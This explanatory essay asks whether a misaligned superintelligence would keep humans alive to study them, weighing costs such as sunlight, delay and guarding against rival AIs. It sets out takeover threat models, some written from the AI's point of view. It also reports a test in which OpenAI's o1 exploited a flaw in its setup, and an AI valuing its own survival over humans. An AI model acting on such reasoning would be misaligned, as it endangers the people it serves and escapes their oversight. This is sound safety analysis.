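# Living humans as a source of data and an object of study for a superintelligence

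## What is the argument that an AI would keep humans alive to learn from them?

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that a machine far more capable than any human would have a selfish reason to keep people alive, because it could learn from them. It could do this without caring about them. A biologist with no fondness for a rare beetle may still guard its habitat, because her research ends if the beetle dies out. On this view, people could matter to a powerful AI in roughly the same way. The argument is a response to a worry about advanced AI and is hard to understand without it, so this section explains the worry first.

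A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human thinkers in practically every field. Nobody has built one. A misaligned AI is an AI whose goals do not include human welfare in the way its makers intended. Such an AI need not be hostile to people. In the standard example, engineers give an AI the goal of producing as many paperclips as possible, and that goal does not include human welfare.

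An agent's final goal is what it wants for its own sake, and its instrumental goals are what it wants only because they help with something else. For the paperclip machine, paperclips are final, while steel and electricity are instrumental. The philosopher Nick Bostrom built two theses on this distinction in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, we can't assume that a machine will be kind or curious just because it is very intelligent. His instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with widely different final goals will still pursue similar instrumental goals, such as staying in existence and gathering resources.

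An AI could destroy humanity without aiming to, because it would seek resources, people live on top of many of them, and nothing in its goals would lead it to avoid harming those people. The World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) includes Hawking's comparison to a hydroelectric project, where the person in charge bears ants no malice but still floods an anthill in the valley. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the 2000s, made the same point about human bodies, which consist of atoms that an AI could use for something else. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023), an open letter asking a future AI to spare humanity, takes Yudkowsky's remark as its premise.

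The learning argument tries to show that a superintelligence would have a reason to spare humanity, because of what it could learn from living humans. Sparing us might take very few of its resources. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber pointed out in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* in 2017 that Earth's biosphere receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. But an AI building solar collectors on a large scale would darken the planet unless it deliberately left a gap, and if it had no reason to spare humans, even that tiny loss of light would be enough reason not to.

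Not everyone accepts that catastrophe is likely. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has used decision theory to examine Bostrom's later claim that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence. Even if Bostrom is wrong about that, the learning argument matters as long as some superintelligence could be indifferent to people, which is a much weaker claim.

### Training data, specimens, curiosities

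An AI could want to learn from people for quite different reasons, and writers on the subject often slide from one to another.

A superintelligence might keep humans alive because it wants training data. Today's language models learned largely from text that people wrote, and a later system might want that supply to continue. Miller and colleagues write that most people would "happily continue generating training data" in exchange for survival under decent conditions. In *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* (2026), a blogger explains why an AI might accept. Data that an AI generates from its own models reflects what those models already contain, but people can surprise it because it does not determine their behaviour. The AI would want a continuing supply of human talk, choices, inventions and mistakes to improve its predictions, which serve whatever final goal it has.

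An AI might instead want to keep humans as specimens to study. Human minds evolved without a designer, and no others of their kind are available for study. An AI that expected to meet other civilisations, or machines they had built, might examine people for clues to what evolution tends to produce elsewhere. A commenter on Tom Dekan's forum post *AI Needs Us?* makes this argument and adds that the AI would need some real humans to calibrate its simulations. *Epistle to the Successor*, another open letter to a future AI, points out that humans had no similarly intelligent entity to compare themselves with until AI arrived. The AI would likewise have only humans to compare itself with. This motive is also instrumental, but the AI could satisfy it by keeping only a small sample of people alive.

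The AI might also be curious and want to watch people as an end in itself. Engineers could build in such a drive, as Schmidhuber has done on a small scale with what he calls artificial curiosity, or training could produce one by accident. A similar motive is the wish to keep people as historical relics because they are the species that made the AI.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that an AI would be curious in this sense. They point out that chess programs win without any drive to win, and that an AI could likewise test hypotheses and learn about the world without fascination (see "Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?" in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). This is a fair objection to assuming curiosity, but it doesn't apply to the other two motives, because an AI can collect data or study a specimen without finding either interesting.

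In all three motives, the AI seeks knowledge from humans rather than labour, leverage or approval. These motives are easily confused with others in practice. Most of the reasons that Miller and colleagues give their imagined reader have nothing to do with learning. For example, the AI might be in a simulation that tests its intentions, or aliens might judge it by how it treated its creators. Apart from the offer of training data, the reason most relevant to learning is option value, the extra worth of a choice that can be undone. An AI that spares people can change its mind later, but one that kills them may discover a use for them when it is too late, or when bringing them back would take more resources than keeping them alive would have.

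### The argument in five steps

Laid out in full, the argument runs like this.

1. The AI wants knowledge that humans carry.
2. Only living humans can supply it.
3. The need lasts.
4. The knowledge is worth more than the best other use of the resources.
5. The people whom the AI keeps for this reason live well.

"Knowledge that humans carry" includes the facts in people's heads, how people behave, how their brains and bodies work, and what their societies will do next. Dekan reaches step 1 by assuming that a superintelligence wants to maximise its knowledge. When a commenter pressed him, he replied that an AI must value learning about more and more complex things to become superintelligent. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis directly contradicts this reply. It is safer to claim only that almost any agent has some use for some knowledge, which leaves open whether it could use the knowledge that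 humans carry.

Step 2 is about substitutes, meaning anything other than a living person that gives the AI the same knowledge, such as a record, a brain scan, a simulation, or another kind of mind. Dekan argues against them that no model of humanity can be complete, because a map is never the territory. He is right about that, but the step also requires that what the model leaves out matters to the AI. For example, people can use a weather forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella, even though it omits nearly everything about the sky.

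An AI's reason to learn from humans might not last, and it would protect them only while it did. Another argument under Dekan's post is that an AI that had successfully calibrated its simulations would have no further need of people. Even Schmidhuber, who is on the optimistic side, wrote in Scientific American that some AIs will remain fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully ...".

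Step 4 compares the usefulness of keeping people alive with what else the AI could do with the same land, energy and matter. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that for almost any goal, people are not the most efficient means, and that an AI in need of varied perspectives could design minds far more diverse than human ones. One of Dekan's critics argues that an AI that wants to know as much as possible also wants more digits of pi, and could use human atoms to compute them. By contrast, Miller and colleagues stress that keeping humanity alive would take very little of the resources at the AI's disposal.

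A single inequality ties these four steps together. Let K be the value to the AI, by its own goals, of everything it still expects to learn from living people. Let S be the value of what it would learn from the best substitute, after subtracting what the substitute costs. Let C be the value of the best other use of the resources that living people take up. The AI has a sufficient learning motive to keep people only while

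K − S > C

Step 1 is the claim that K is above zero. Step 2 is that S is well below K, step 3 that the gap lasts over time, and step 4 that the gap is larger than C. If any of the four fails, the AI has no reason of this kind to keep anyone alive. The inequality also shows why two popular arguments fail. If keeping people alive takes few resources, C is small, but K − S is still zero or less if a scan would do as well as a person. Human knowledge could also be very valuable without giving the AI a reason to keep people alive, if the AI can get that knowledge some other way. Option value raises K, because K includes uses for people that the AI cannot yet name, each weighted by its probability.

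The inequality may also hold for some number of people and fail for more. The first thousand people an AI studied would probably teach it much more than the last thousand out of eight billion. A reply to Miller and colleagues, also titled *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* but giving reasons not to preserve humanity, concedes that some of their arguments justify keeping some humans around, though nowhere near the present number. So even if steps 1 to 4 all hold, they secure the survival of some people, and whether they secure the survival of most depends on how fast the value of studying each additional person falls.

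Survival does not imply welfare, and the inequality does not account for how people feel, so the argument needs step 5 to conclude that people would have good lives. An AI that keeps people for study has reason to maintain whatever the study requires, which might include fear, isolation or controlled breeding. Learning would give it reason to treat people well only if the knowledge it wanted required free and healthy people, which is a much more specific claim than step 1. One reader of the letter by Miller and colleagues worried that pleading for preservation trades a risk of extinction for a risk of mass suffering. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if an AI did find something like humans the most fascinating thing possible, the outcome would likely be horrible. Their prediction could be wrong, but the argument would still need step 5.

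Suppose someone gives each step a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true. The chance that steps 1 to 4 all hold is then about 24%, and adding step 5 lowers it to about 17%. These figures are invented, and multiplying this way can mislead, since splitting any conclusion into enough steps can make it look unlikely. Steps 2 and 3 also overlap, because a substitute that falls short today may be good enough later. People might survive even if the argument failed. The AI might spare them in a trade, or because its training left it with some slight regard for them. Still, anyone relying on this argument alone for humanity's survival needs to be very confident in each of the first four steps.

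### Who has argued it

Dekan is one of several people who have made some version of the case in public. Others, by date:

- 2009: Schmidhuber gave a talk on the subject at the Singularity Summit, where Yudkowsky objected in the question session, as he recalls in If Anyone Builds It's *Taking the AI’s Perspective*.
- 2017: Schmidhuber predicted in The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) that AIs would be intensely interested in people until they understood life and civilisation.
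- 2021: Alexey Turchin, a Russian transhumanist, argued in a letter to future AIs, which proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity From a Malicious AI* (2021) quotes, that exterminating humanity would not serve their own goals.
- Spring 2023: Miller and colleagues drew on Turchin for their own letter and added the offer of training data.
- July 2023: Elon Musk launched his company xAI with the claim, in Verdict's report, that humanity is "much more interesting than not-humanity".
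- March 2026: the blogger behind *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* described humans as a source of surprises that an AI could not produce for itself.

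## How much would an AI with unrelated goals gain by studying humans?

An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would study people if doing so helped it make more. The size of the gain depends on which of its choices would change as a result. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information, and their definition can be used to estimate K, the value to the AI of what it could still learn from living people.

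### Information that changes no decision is worth nothing

Suppose an agent has to pick one of several actions, and how well each one works out depends on some fact X that the agent doesn't know. If it can't find out X, the best it can do is take the action with the highest expected result. If it can find out first, it takes whichever action is best for the answer it gets, and its expected result is the average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is. The value of information (VOI) is the second expected result minus the first. If U(a, x) is the result of action a when X turns out to be x, then

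VOI(X) = E[ max U(a, x) ] − max E[ U(a, x) ]

where "max" picks the best action and "E" averages over the possible values of X. The only difference between the two terms is the order. In the first the agent learns and then chooses, and in the second it chooses without learning.

For example, suppose a paperclip-making AI wants to build a factory near a town and thinks there is a 20% chance that the townspeople will attack it. It can build the factory with or without guards. Guards use up steel. The results, in millions of paperclips, are:

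| | No attack (80%) | Attack (20%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build without guards | 100 | 10 | 82 |
| Build with guards | 90 | 90 | 90 |

If the AI can't find out what the town will do, it builds with guards and expects 90 million paperclips. If it can find out, it includes guards only when an attack is coming, so it expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 98 million. Knowing the town's intentions is therefore worth 8 million paperclips, and the AI should give up no more than that to learn them.

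Now suppose the AI has grown so strong that it would lose only 5 million paperclips in an attack. Without guards it gets 100 million if the town doesn't attack and 95 million if it does, and with guards it gets 90 million either way. It does better without guards whatever the town does, so it expects 99 million whether or not it learns the town's plans, and the information is worth nothing. The AI is just as uncertain about the townspeople as before, but none of its decisions depend on them now.

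David Poole and Alan Mackworth set out the general rules in *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of their textbook on artificial intelligence. The value of information is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. It is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. It is also an upper limit on how much an imperfect source, such as a noisy sensor, is worth to the agent. This last rule matters for the learning argument because people would be an imperfect source on many things an AI might want to know, such as how aliens think.

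*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares two measures that decision analysts have used for the value of information to agents that care about risk: the increase in expected utility, and the highest price the agent would pay for the information. The two are equal for an AI whose utility is the number of paperclips, because it can pay in paperclips.

### What a paperclip maker would want to know about people

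Knowing more about humans wouldn't change most decisions about making paperclips, which concern ore, energy and machinery, but it could change three kinds.

The most urgent thing for the AI to learn about humans is how to handle their resistance. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, estimates that for a young AI, being switched off would be a billion times worse than going without the atoms in human bodies. An AI in that position would gain a great deal by predicting what people will do. But this can't be a reason to keep people alive, because the AI needs to predict their resistance only while they are there to resist, and the danger they pose is also a reason to get rid of them. Once the AI is secure, it is in the position of the stronger AI in the factory example, and the knowledge is worth little or nothing.

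An AI that can prevent resistance also has less need to predict it. In one of Poole and Mackworth's examples, an agent has to decide whether to call the fire brigade when someone may have tampered with the alarm. Its best policy is worth −22.6 on their scale. A sensor that detects tampering raises this to −20.9, and the power to decide whether tampering happens raises it to −20.7, so control is worth slightly more than knowledge here. But control can also do harm. If the agent decides whether there is smoke without knowing whether there is a fire, the value falls to −23.2, because smoke is no longer evidence of fire. An AI that dictated everything people did would likewise lose whatever it could have learned from their behaviour about minds like theirs.

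The AI might also want to reuse human technology. It would start with human mines, power stations and chip factories, and some of the knowledge that keeps them running is not written down. An experienced technician could be very useful to it in the first few years. But a superintelligence could work out what the technician knows, and once it had factories of its own design, it would no longer need that knowledge. Turchin similarly thinks an early AI might use human labour and a later one might not need it.

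Predicting other minds is the use of studying humans most likely to remain after a takeover. Turchin suggests that an AI would want to estimate how likely something like itself was to arise. This would help it explain why humans have seen no sign of aliens and predict what kinds of alien AI it might meet in space. He thinks it would make the estimate by running simulations of the human past, which would be harder to build if it had killed everyone early on. *why asi might preserve its progenitors* draws on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which suggests that humanity may have appeared early in cosmic history and that other expanding civilisations are likely to follow. The essay argues in part that an AI could show other civilisations its restraint by sparing its creators, a motive that concerns reputation rather than learning.

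An AI that expected to meet aliens would have a lot at stake, so even slightly better predictions could be very valuable, but only if they changed what the AI did. If the sensible policy is to prepare for the most capable and hostile civilisation that physics allows, the AI will do that whatever it learns about human psychology, and studying people for this purpose again has no value. Studying people could be worth something if the policy depends on whether evolved species tend to keep their agreements.

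Option value comes on top of these three uses.

### What it would cost to leave people alive

The cost that writers discuss most is the gap that an AI would have to leave in its solar collectors to keep Earth lit. Its size follows from simple geometry. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with area πR², where R is Earth's radius. At Earth's distance d, the Sun's light is spread over a sphere with area 4πd². Earth's share is therefore

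πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

With R at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, this is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 4.5 parts in ten billion.

An AI that wanted only living human bodies could feed them on a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth now. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all living people together need about 800 gigawatts. Earth receives about 200,000 times that amount from the Sun. Producing food takes more energy than the body gets from it, but the fraction needed would still be small.

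Leaving people alive could also slow the AI down. If it covered Earth with industry as fast as it could, the waste heat might boil the oceans, so to keep people alive it would have to build more slowly, build elsewhere or put people in shelters first. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that this would delay the AI's expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. Distant galaxies are moving away, so an AI that sets out later can reach slightly fewer of them. But if the expansion lasts ten billion years, a month is about one part in a hundred billion. Redwood Research puts the loss at probably well under a billionth of everything the AI could ever reach. If the AI kept people only as computer models of their brains, the loss might be nearer a trillionth.

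The last drawback of keeping people alive is the risk that they build a rival AI. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance that they succeed and that the first AI then loses everything. The expected loss is one billionth of all it has, more than twice what it would lose by giving up the sunlight that reaches Earth. So even a very small risk of a rival could be the largest drawback. The AI could reduce the risk by keeping people away from advanced computers and watching them. Ten robot guards for every person, each using as much power as a human body, would need 8,000 gigawatts, about one part in 20,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A rival that started on one planet would also be little threat to an AI with factories across the solar system, so the risk would matter most to an AI that had only just taken control.

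### Would it pay so small a price?

Yudkowsky argues that an AI with no reason to leave Earth alone won't do so, however little it would give up. He is answering people who hear these figures and often conclude that a superintelligence would spare Earth because it would lose almost nothing. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's output corresponds to $77.18 of that fortune. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77.18, but he won't do it merely because he can.

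The possibility of trade would not necessarily protect people from a superintelligence. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the time the more productive country needs to make its hot dogs and buns from 26 hours to 25, and cuts the less productive country's time from 50 hours to 45. But this calculation assumes that both countries go on existing. The chance to trade their labour did not protect horses once cars arrived, because their work was no longer worth the hay it took to feed them. Similarly, to sell Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77, it isn't enough that he would get more than $77 of enjoyment out of it. He must also be unable to buy it for less elsewhere. The argument that a superintelligence would keep people alive to learn from them has the same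 problem, because it could get the knowledge with fewer resources by scanning or simulating them.

Yudkowsky also has to assume that the AI wants all the sunlight it can get, though it might be content with a modest amount. He replies that companies make more money from AIs that push hard at difficult problems, so they will keep building them. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which in a 2024 security test found that the server it was supposed to break into had failed to start. It used a flaw in the test setup to start the server itself and got the answer that way. This is evidence that training can produce persistence on a task, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want the whole output of the Sun.

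Redwood Research thinks that a very small motive to keep people alive could be enough, because an AI would have to give up so little to do it. Its notes put the chance that a misaligned AI would have at least a small motive at about 85%, and the chance that such a motive exists and is sufficient at about 70%. These are guesses, and one reader who found the reasoning sensible still put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. The notes also list ways a small motive could fail. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay would lose it more than a millionth of what it values. Several AIs might be racing for resources, so that none could delay without falling behind. Or the AI might never get round to acting on the motive, as people and organisations rarely get round to their least important goals.

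Yudkowsky and Redwood Research disagree less than these numbers suggest. Redwood Research agrees that people would die if an AI with all the power had no motive to keep them alive. The main motives it considers are that the AI might care slightly about people for their own sake, or that another powerful being might offer it something in return for sparing them. A wish to learn from people would be another small motive, and it too could be enough because keeping them alive would take few resources, provided that K − S is above zero.

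As an example with invented numbers, let one unit be a billionth of the Sun's output over the AI's whole working life. Suppose that by keeping people the AI loses 0.45 units to sunlight, 0.05 to delay, and 0.5 to guards and the remaining risk of a rival, so the total loss, C, is 1 unit. Suppose also that what the AI could learn from living people would raise its output by one part in a million, so K is 1,000 units. If it has no substitute, S is zero and the AI gains 999 units by keeping people. If it can scan everyone and get 99.95% of the value that way, after subtracting the resources the scans use, S is 999.5. Keeping people then adds only half a unit of value, which is less than the 1 unit lost, so the AI doesn't keep them.

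In general, this motive keeps people alive only if the best substitute supplies less than 1 − C/K of the knowledge's value. With C at 1, the threshold is 99.9% when K is 1,000 and 50% when K is 2. The more valuable the knowledge is, the better the substitute has to be before the AI can do without people.

Knowledge about people is worth more to an AI with larger operations. It can use the same fact in every star system it occupies, while the gap in its collectors around the Sun stays the same size. If it had a billion stars and the same knowledge raised the output of each by a millionth, K would be a billion times larger than with one star and C would barely change, apart from the larger loss if a rival did appear. A substitute that lost even a trillionth of the value would then not be good enough. This is probably the best reply that defenders of the learning argument have to the claim that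 an AI would settle for a good copy. But a scan can leave out a great deal about a person without losing any of the value, because details that would change none of the AI's decisions are worth nothing, however many stars it has.

### Turchin's letter to future AIs

Turchin argues most directly that an AI would benefit from preserving people. He addresses his argument to Young AI, his term for a system that has begun to improve itself but is not yet a superintelligence. He claims that people are worth little to an AI, but more than their atoms.

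Turchin first estimates how much matter an AI would need to house everyone alive in space stations. The International Space Station weighs about 300 tons and supports six people, or 50 tons per person. He assumes that an AI could manage with 10 tons per person, or about 100 billion tons in total. Earth weighs 60 billion times as much, and he takes it to be about half of the solid matter that is easy to reach in the inner solar system. Housing all of humanity would therefore use less than one part in a hundred billion of that matter. Even at 50 tons per person, the share would be only a few parts in a hundred billion.

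Turchin adds up the benefits of preserving people, then subtracts the risks they pose and the value of their atoms and habitat. The benefits include satisfying anyone who might be running the AI's world as a simulation, honouring deals with other possible minds, and "other instrumental uses of humans", which include what an AI could learn from them. He points out that each person carries a lot of unique information that would be almost impossible to reconstruct later. He thinks it is safe to say that humans are worth 1% of the total utility of all the resources available to an AI.

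He doesn't derive the 1%, and a little later he calls the value of humans to an AI small and speculative. Still, 1% is a billion times larger than his figure for the atoms, so he could be wrong by a factor of a million and the sum would still favour preserving people. His larger problem is that he leaves out substitutes. He gives rough masses for several ways of preserving humanity, and it is easy to turn them into shares of the available matter:

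| What the AI keeps | Mass | Share of easily available solid matter |
|---|---|---|
| Information about humans | a few milligrams | about 10⁻³¹ |
| A small group of people in one space base | a few thousand tons | less than 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Everyone, in space stations | about 100 billion tons | about 10⁻¹¹ |
| The whole Earth | 6 × 10²¹ tons | about half |

If the AI wants the unique information in people's heads, the option in the first row might provide it with a tiny fraction of the resources the third row requires. Turchin partly accepts this. He advises an AI that must kill humanity to do it reversibly, by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them, so that it can bring people back if it finds a use for them. He concludes only that any AI will want to keep some humans alive, which the second row would satisfy. As for the whole Earth, he argues that its strong gravity makes it a worse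 place to mine than the asteroid belt, and that it might be one of the most unusual planets in the universe and so worth preserving for the information it holds.

Turchin estimates a chance of about 1% that *Message to Any Future AI*, or a better letter, would make an unsafe AI safer. One objection to his 2017 summary of the letter was that an AI would discount his arguments, because he would argue against his own extermination whether or not they were true. Turchin replied that an interested party may be the one who finds the strongest arguments. The objection does count against figures that rest on his word, like the 1%, but not against the weight of a space station, which an AI could check for itself.

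### Are people ever the best means to an end?

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more general case against the learning argument in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They give the example of an AI that cares about symmetry. It could rearrange the atoms in people into more symmetrical things, or turn human cities into factories that make symmetrical objects faster. It therefore might not protect people, even though their bodies are roughly symmetrical and they make car wheels, which are very symmetrical.

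Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that the AI has some strange idea of symmetry on which human bodies score extremely well. The people alive today would still not be the most symmetrical people possible. The AI could clone the most symmetrical person many times or engineer even better ones, and it would store them with as few resources as it could, much as farmers do with chickens. Yudkowsky and Soares say the same reasoning applies equally to an AI that values truth, because people would come nowhere near the maximum on whatever measure of truth it used.

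To be "most efficient", people only need to be the best use of the small share of the AI's resources that they take up. That is the condition K − S > C again. It is still a hard condition to meet for a paperclip maker, which never has enough paperclips and so always has another use for the energy.

The first half of the symmetry argument works because many things are symmetrical, so the AI can always look for something more symmetrical. It would not apply to an AI that wanted to know about actual humans. A historian who wants to know how Venice was governed can't find out by studying a better-designed city, and an AI that wants to know how humans behave can't find out by turning them into something else. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an AI could find endless truths in arithmetic, but it would not learn about people from them.

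*If Anyone Builds It* also notes that a human and an AI playing chess together now do worse than the AI alone, and that doctors using an AI often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI does without them. These are good reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would want human colleagues. They don't show that it would have no use for human subjects, since biologists learn from studying beetles that know nothing about biology.

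The second half of the argument is much stronger. An AI that needed actual humans would still choose which ones to keep, how many, and in what conditions. It probably wouldn't clone a single person, as the symmetry lover would, because it would learn less about humans from a thousand copies of one person than from a thousand different people. But it could also learn about actual humans from records of them, which take fewer resources to keep than people do.

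An AI could want knowledge of actual humans for its own sake only if its training or its makers had given it that goal. An AI whose only goal is making paperclips would want to know about people only to help it decide something else, such as how to deal with an alien fleet, and any other evidence that led it to the same decision would work just as well.

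## Would a superintelligence still need humans as training data?

A paperclip maker could use knowledge about people in only a few of its decisions. But people also teach AI systems about everything else, from physics to tax law, and AI companies pay billions of dollars a year for that teaching. If a superintelligence still needed human teachers, K would be much larger than the value of predicting human behaviour. So it matters whether it would still need them once people are no longer better than machines at the things they teach.

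### What people supply today

Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an investigation of the trade in training data, describes three stages in building a language model. In pre-training, the model learns language and general knowledge from web pages, books and published code. In mid-training, it learns from carefully selected code, mathematics and academic writing. In post-training, it imitates expert demonstrations and then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks in simulated environments and adjusts according to the scores it receives.

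People write most of the text and many of the demonstrations used to train models. They also rate models' answers and design tasks and tests. OpenAI's GDPval test has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that the experts who helped write them averaged 14 years of experience.

The supply of public text is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is about 0.8 of an English word. The paper gives an 80% chance that language models will exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032. Training sets typically hold 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), so even the top of that range is about a fifteenth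 of the estimated stock. Z Finance reports that companies have already used nearly all the good public text, which could also be true if "good" is a strict enough standard.

Public text is a small part of what people produce. If eight billion people each speak 10,000 words a day, they produce about 100 trillion tokens daily, so three days of speech would match the whole stock of public text. An AI that kept people alive and recorded them would have plenty of human data. Most of it would be very repetitive, though, and the AI would need a reason to want more.

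Companies certainly want more for now, and they pay specialist firms to find experts who can supply it:

- Surge AI had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, by the Forbes figure that Z Finance cites.
- Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, now earns nearly $1 billion a year from AI training before it pays its contractors. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts the figure a year earlier at $5 million to $10 million.
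- Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. It pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its experts, as 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, reports from The Information's account of a financial document.
- OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and training environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030, according to ForkLog.

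These sums show that human data is valuable to companies whose models still make mistakes that experts can correct, and whose customers are human. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, claims that demand for specialised human knowledge grows as models become more capable. He runs Mercor and was announcing $750 million of new investment at a $20 billion valuation, so he has a financial interest in the claim. His explanation is that professional work depends on knowing both how to do a task and how a particular company does it. A superintelligence could work out how to do the task, but it could not work out a company's habits from first principles. It would need to know them only if it wanted to work for that company.

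The price of human data is also a poor guide to its value. Z Finance describes orders worth 5 million yuan that pass through several subcontractors, leaving only 1.5 to 3 yuan for each item. It also describes suppliers who prepare the first 5% of an order carefully and pad out the rest. AI companies now train models with and without a supplier's data and drop suppliers whose data makes no difference. A superintelligence could use the same test to find out whether human data still improves its models.

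### Model collapse

The best-known evidence that AI needs human data is model collapse, the decline that can occur when models train on earlier models' output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, explained why it happens and demonstrated it in a small language model.

Suppose one sentence in 10,000 mentions a rare beetle. A model learns this frequency perfectly and then writes 10,000 sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the beetle, in which case a second model trained only on those sentences will never learn that the beetle exists, and neither will any later model. If two sentences happen to mention it, the second model will treat the beetle as twice as common as it is. The frequency of every other topic also shifts by chance in each generation. Rare topics tend to disappear first, and if the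 process goes on long enough, all the sentences end up the same. Population geneticists call this process genetic drift, and it can eliminate rare genes from a small population.

Real models can also err because they are too simple for their data, such as a bell curve with one peak fitted to data that has two. The training procedure may also fail to find the best model. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the one before, the curve eventually narrows to a single point, and its expected distance from the original data grows without limit.

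The researchers started with OPT-125m, a language model from Meta that is tiny by current standards, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles cut the average from 115 to 34. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model predict the 64 tokens that followed each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model. They continued for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

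When the researchers kept none of the original articles, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose by 20 to 28 points. In one example, the first model continued a passage about the builders of medieval church towers with muddled claims about church architecture. Given the same passage, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They tried penalising repetition, but this made the later models worse.

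In another version of the experiment, a random 10% of the original articles went back into the training data at every generation, and the models made ten passes through the data instead of five. Performance got only slightly worse.

The design was a harsh one. No new human text entered at any point, and the method of choosing each continuation favoured the most probable wording, which probably removed rare material faster than ordinary sampling would. A larger model with much more data would lose information more slowly. It would still lose some, because any finite sample can miss rare things. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on mathematical limits of AI systems, gives a minimum rate for data that follows a bell curve in many dimensions. After T generations with no real data, the expected distance between the model's distribution and the true one is at least

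1 − exp(−T²d / 128πn)

where d is the effective number of dimensions, n is the smallest sample in any generation, and the distance runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With 1,000 dimensions and a million samples, the minimum is about 0.02 after 100 generations and 0.92 after 1,000. Decline can therefore be almost invisible for a long time and then become severe.

### Why a library would prevent it

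Model collapse is much less of a problem if the AI trains on its own output along with the real data instead of replacing the real data.

Suppose that an AI estimates the average height of adults from a batch of real measurements, and that sampling error gives this estimate an expected squared error of 1. The AI then generates an equal number of invented measurements around its estimate. If it discards the real measurements and estimates the average again from the invented ones, the new batch adds its own sampling error, and the total becomes 2. After t rounds of this, the expected squared error is t + 1.

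If the AI keeps every batch, the one it adds in round t is only one of t + 1 batches. Its fresh error counts for 1/(t + 1) as much, and the squared error for 1/(t + 1)². The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. By contrast, if the AI measured new people in every round, its error would keep falling.

| Rounds after the first batch | Invented data replaces real data | Invented data joins real data | Real data from new people each round |
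|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

So an AI that keeps its original human data can go on training indefinitely without collapse, at least in this simple case. Model collapse is therefore a reason to preserve good human data, which doesn't require living people. But invented measurements never bring the error below 1, however many the AI generates, because they contain no new information about anyone's height, which only new people can provide.

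Language models are much more complicated than an average, but researchers have reached similar conclusions about them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls continued use of real human data the standard remedy. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that models trained only on synthetic data inevitably collapse, and that accumulating real data can mitigate this.

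The same review warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Whether it does depends on how collapse is defined, and *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions in use. Under the strictest, collapse is any increase in error compared with training on the real data alone, so the rise from 1 to 1.25 in the table would count. Under another, collapse happens only when models lose rare cases. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares synthetic data with the same amount of natural data, which is a hard standard to meet. By that standard, after nine rounds, the AI that adds invented heights to real ones has more than 15 times the error it would have had if all the heights were real.

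*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) tested a language model on school mathematics problems after training it on synthetic data accumulated over several rounds. Skills that were already strong could improve while weak ones got worse. The paper proposes identifying the weak skills and generating data for them, which doesn't require more human data in general.

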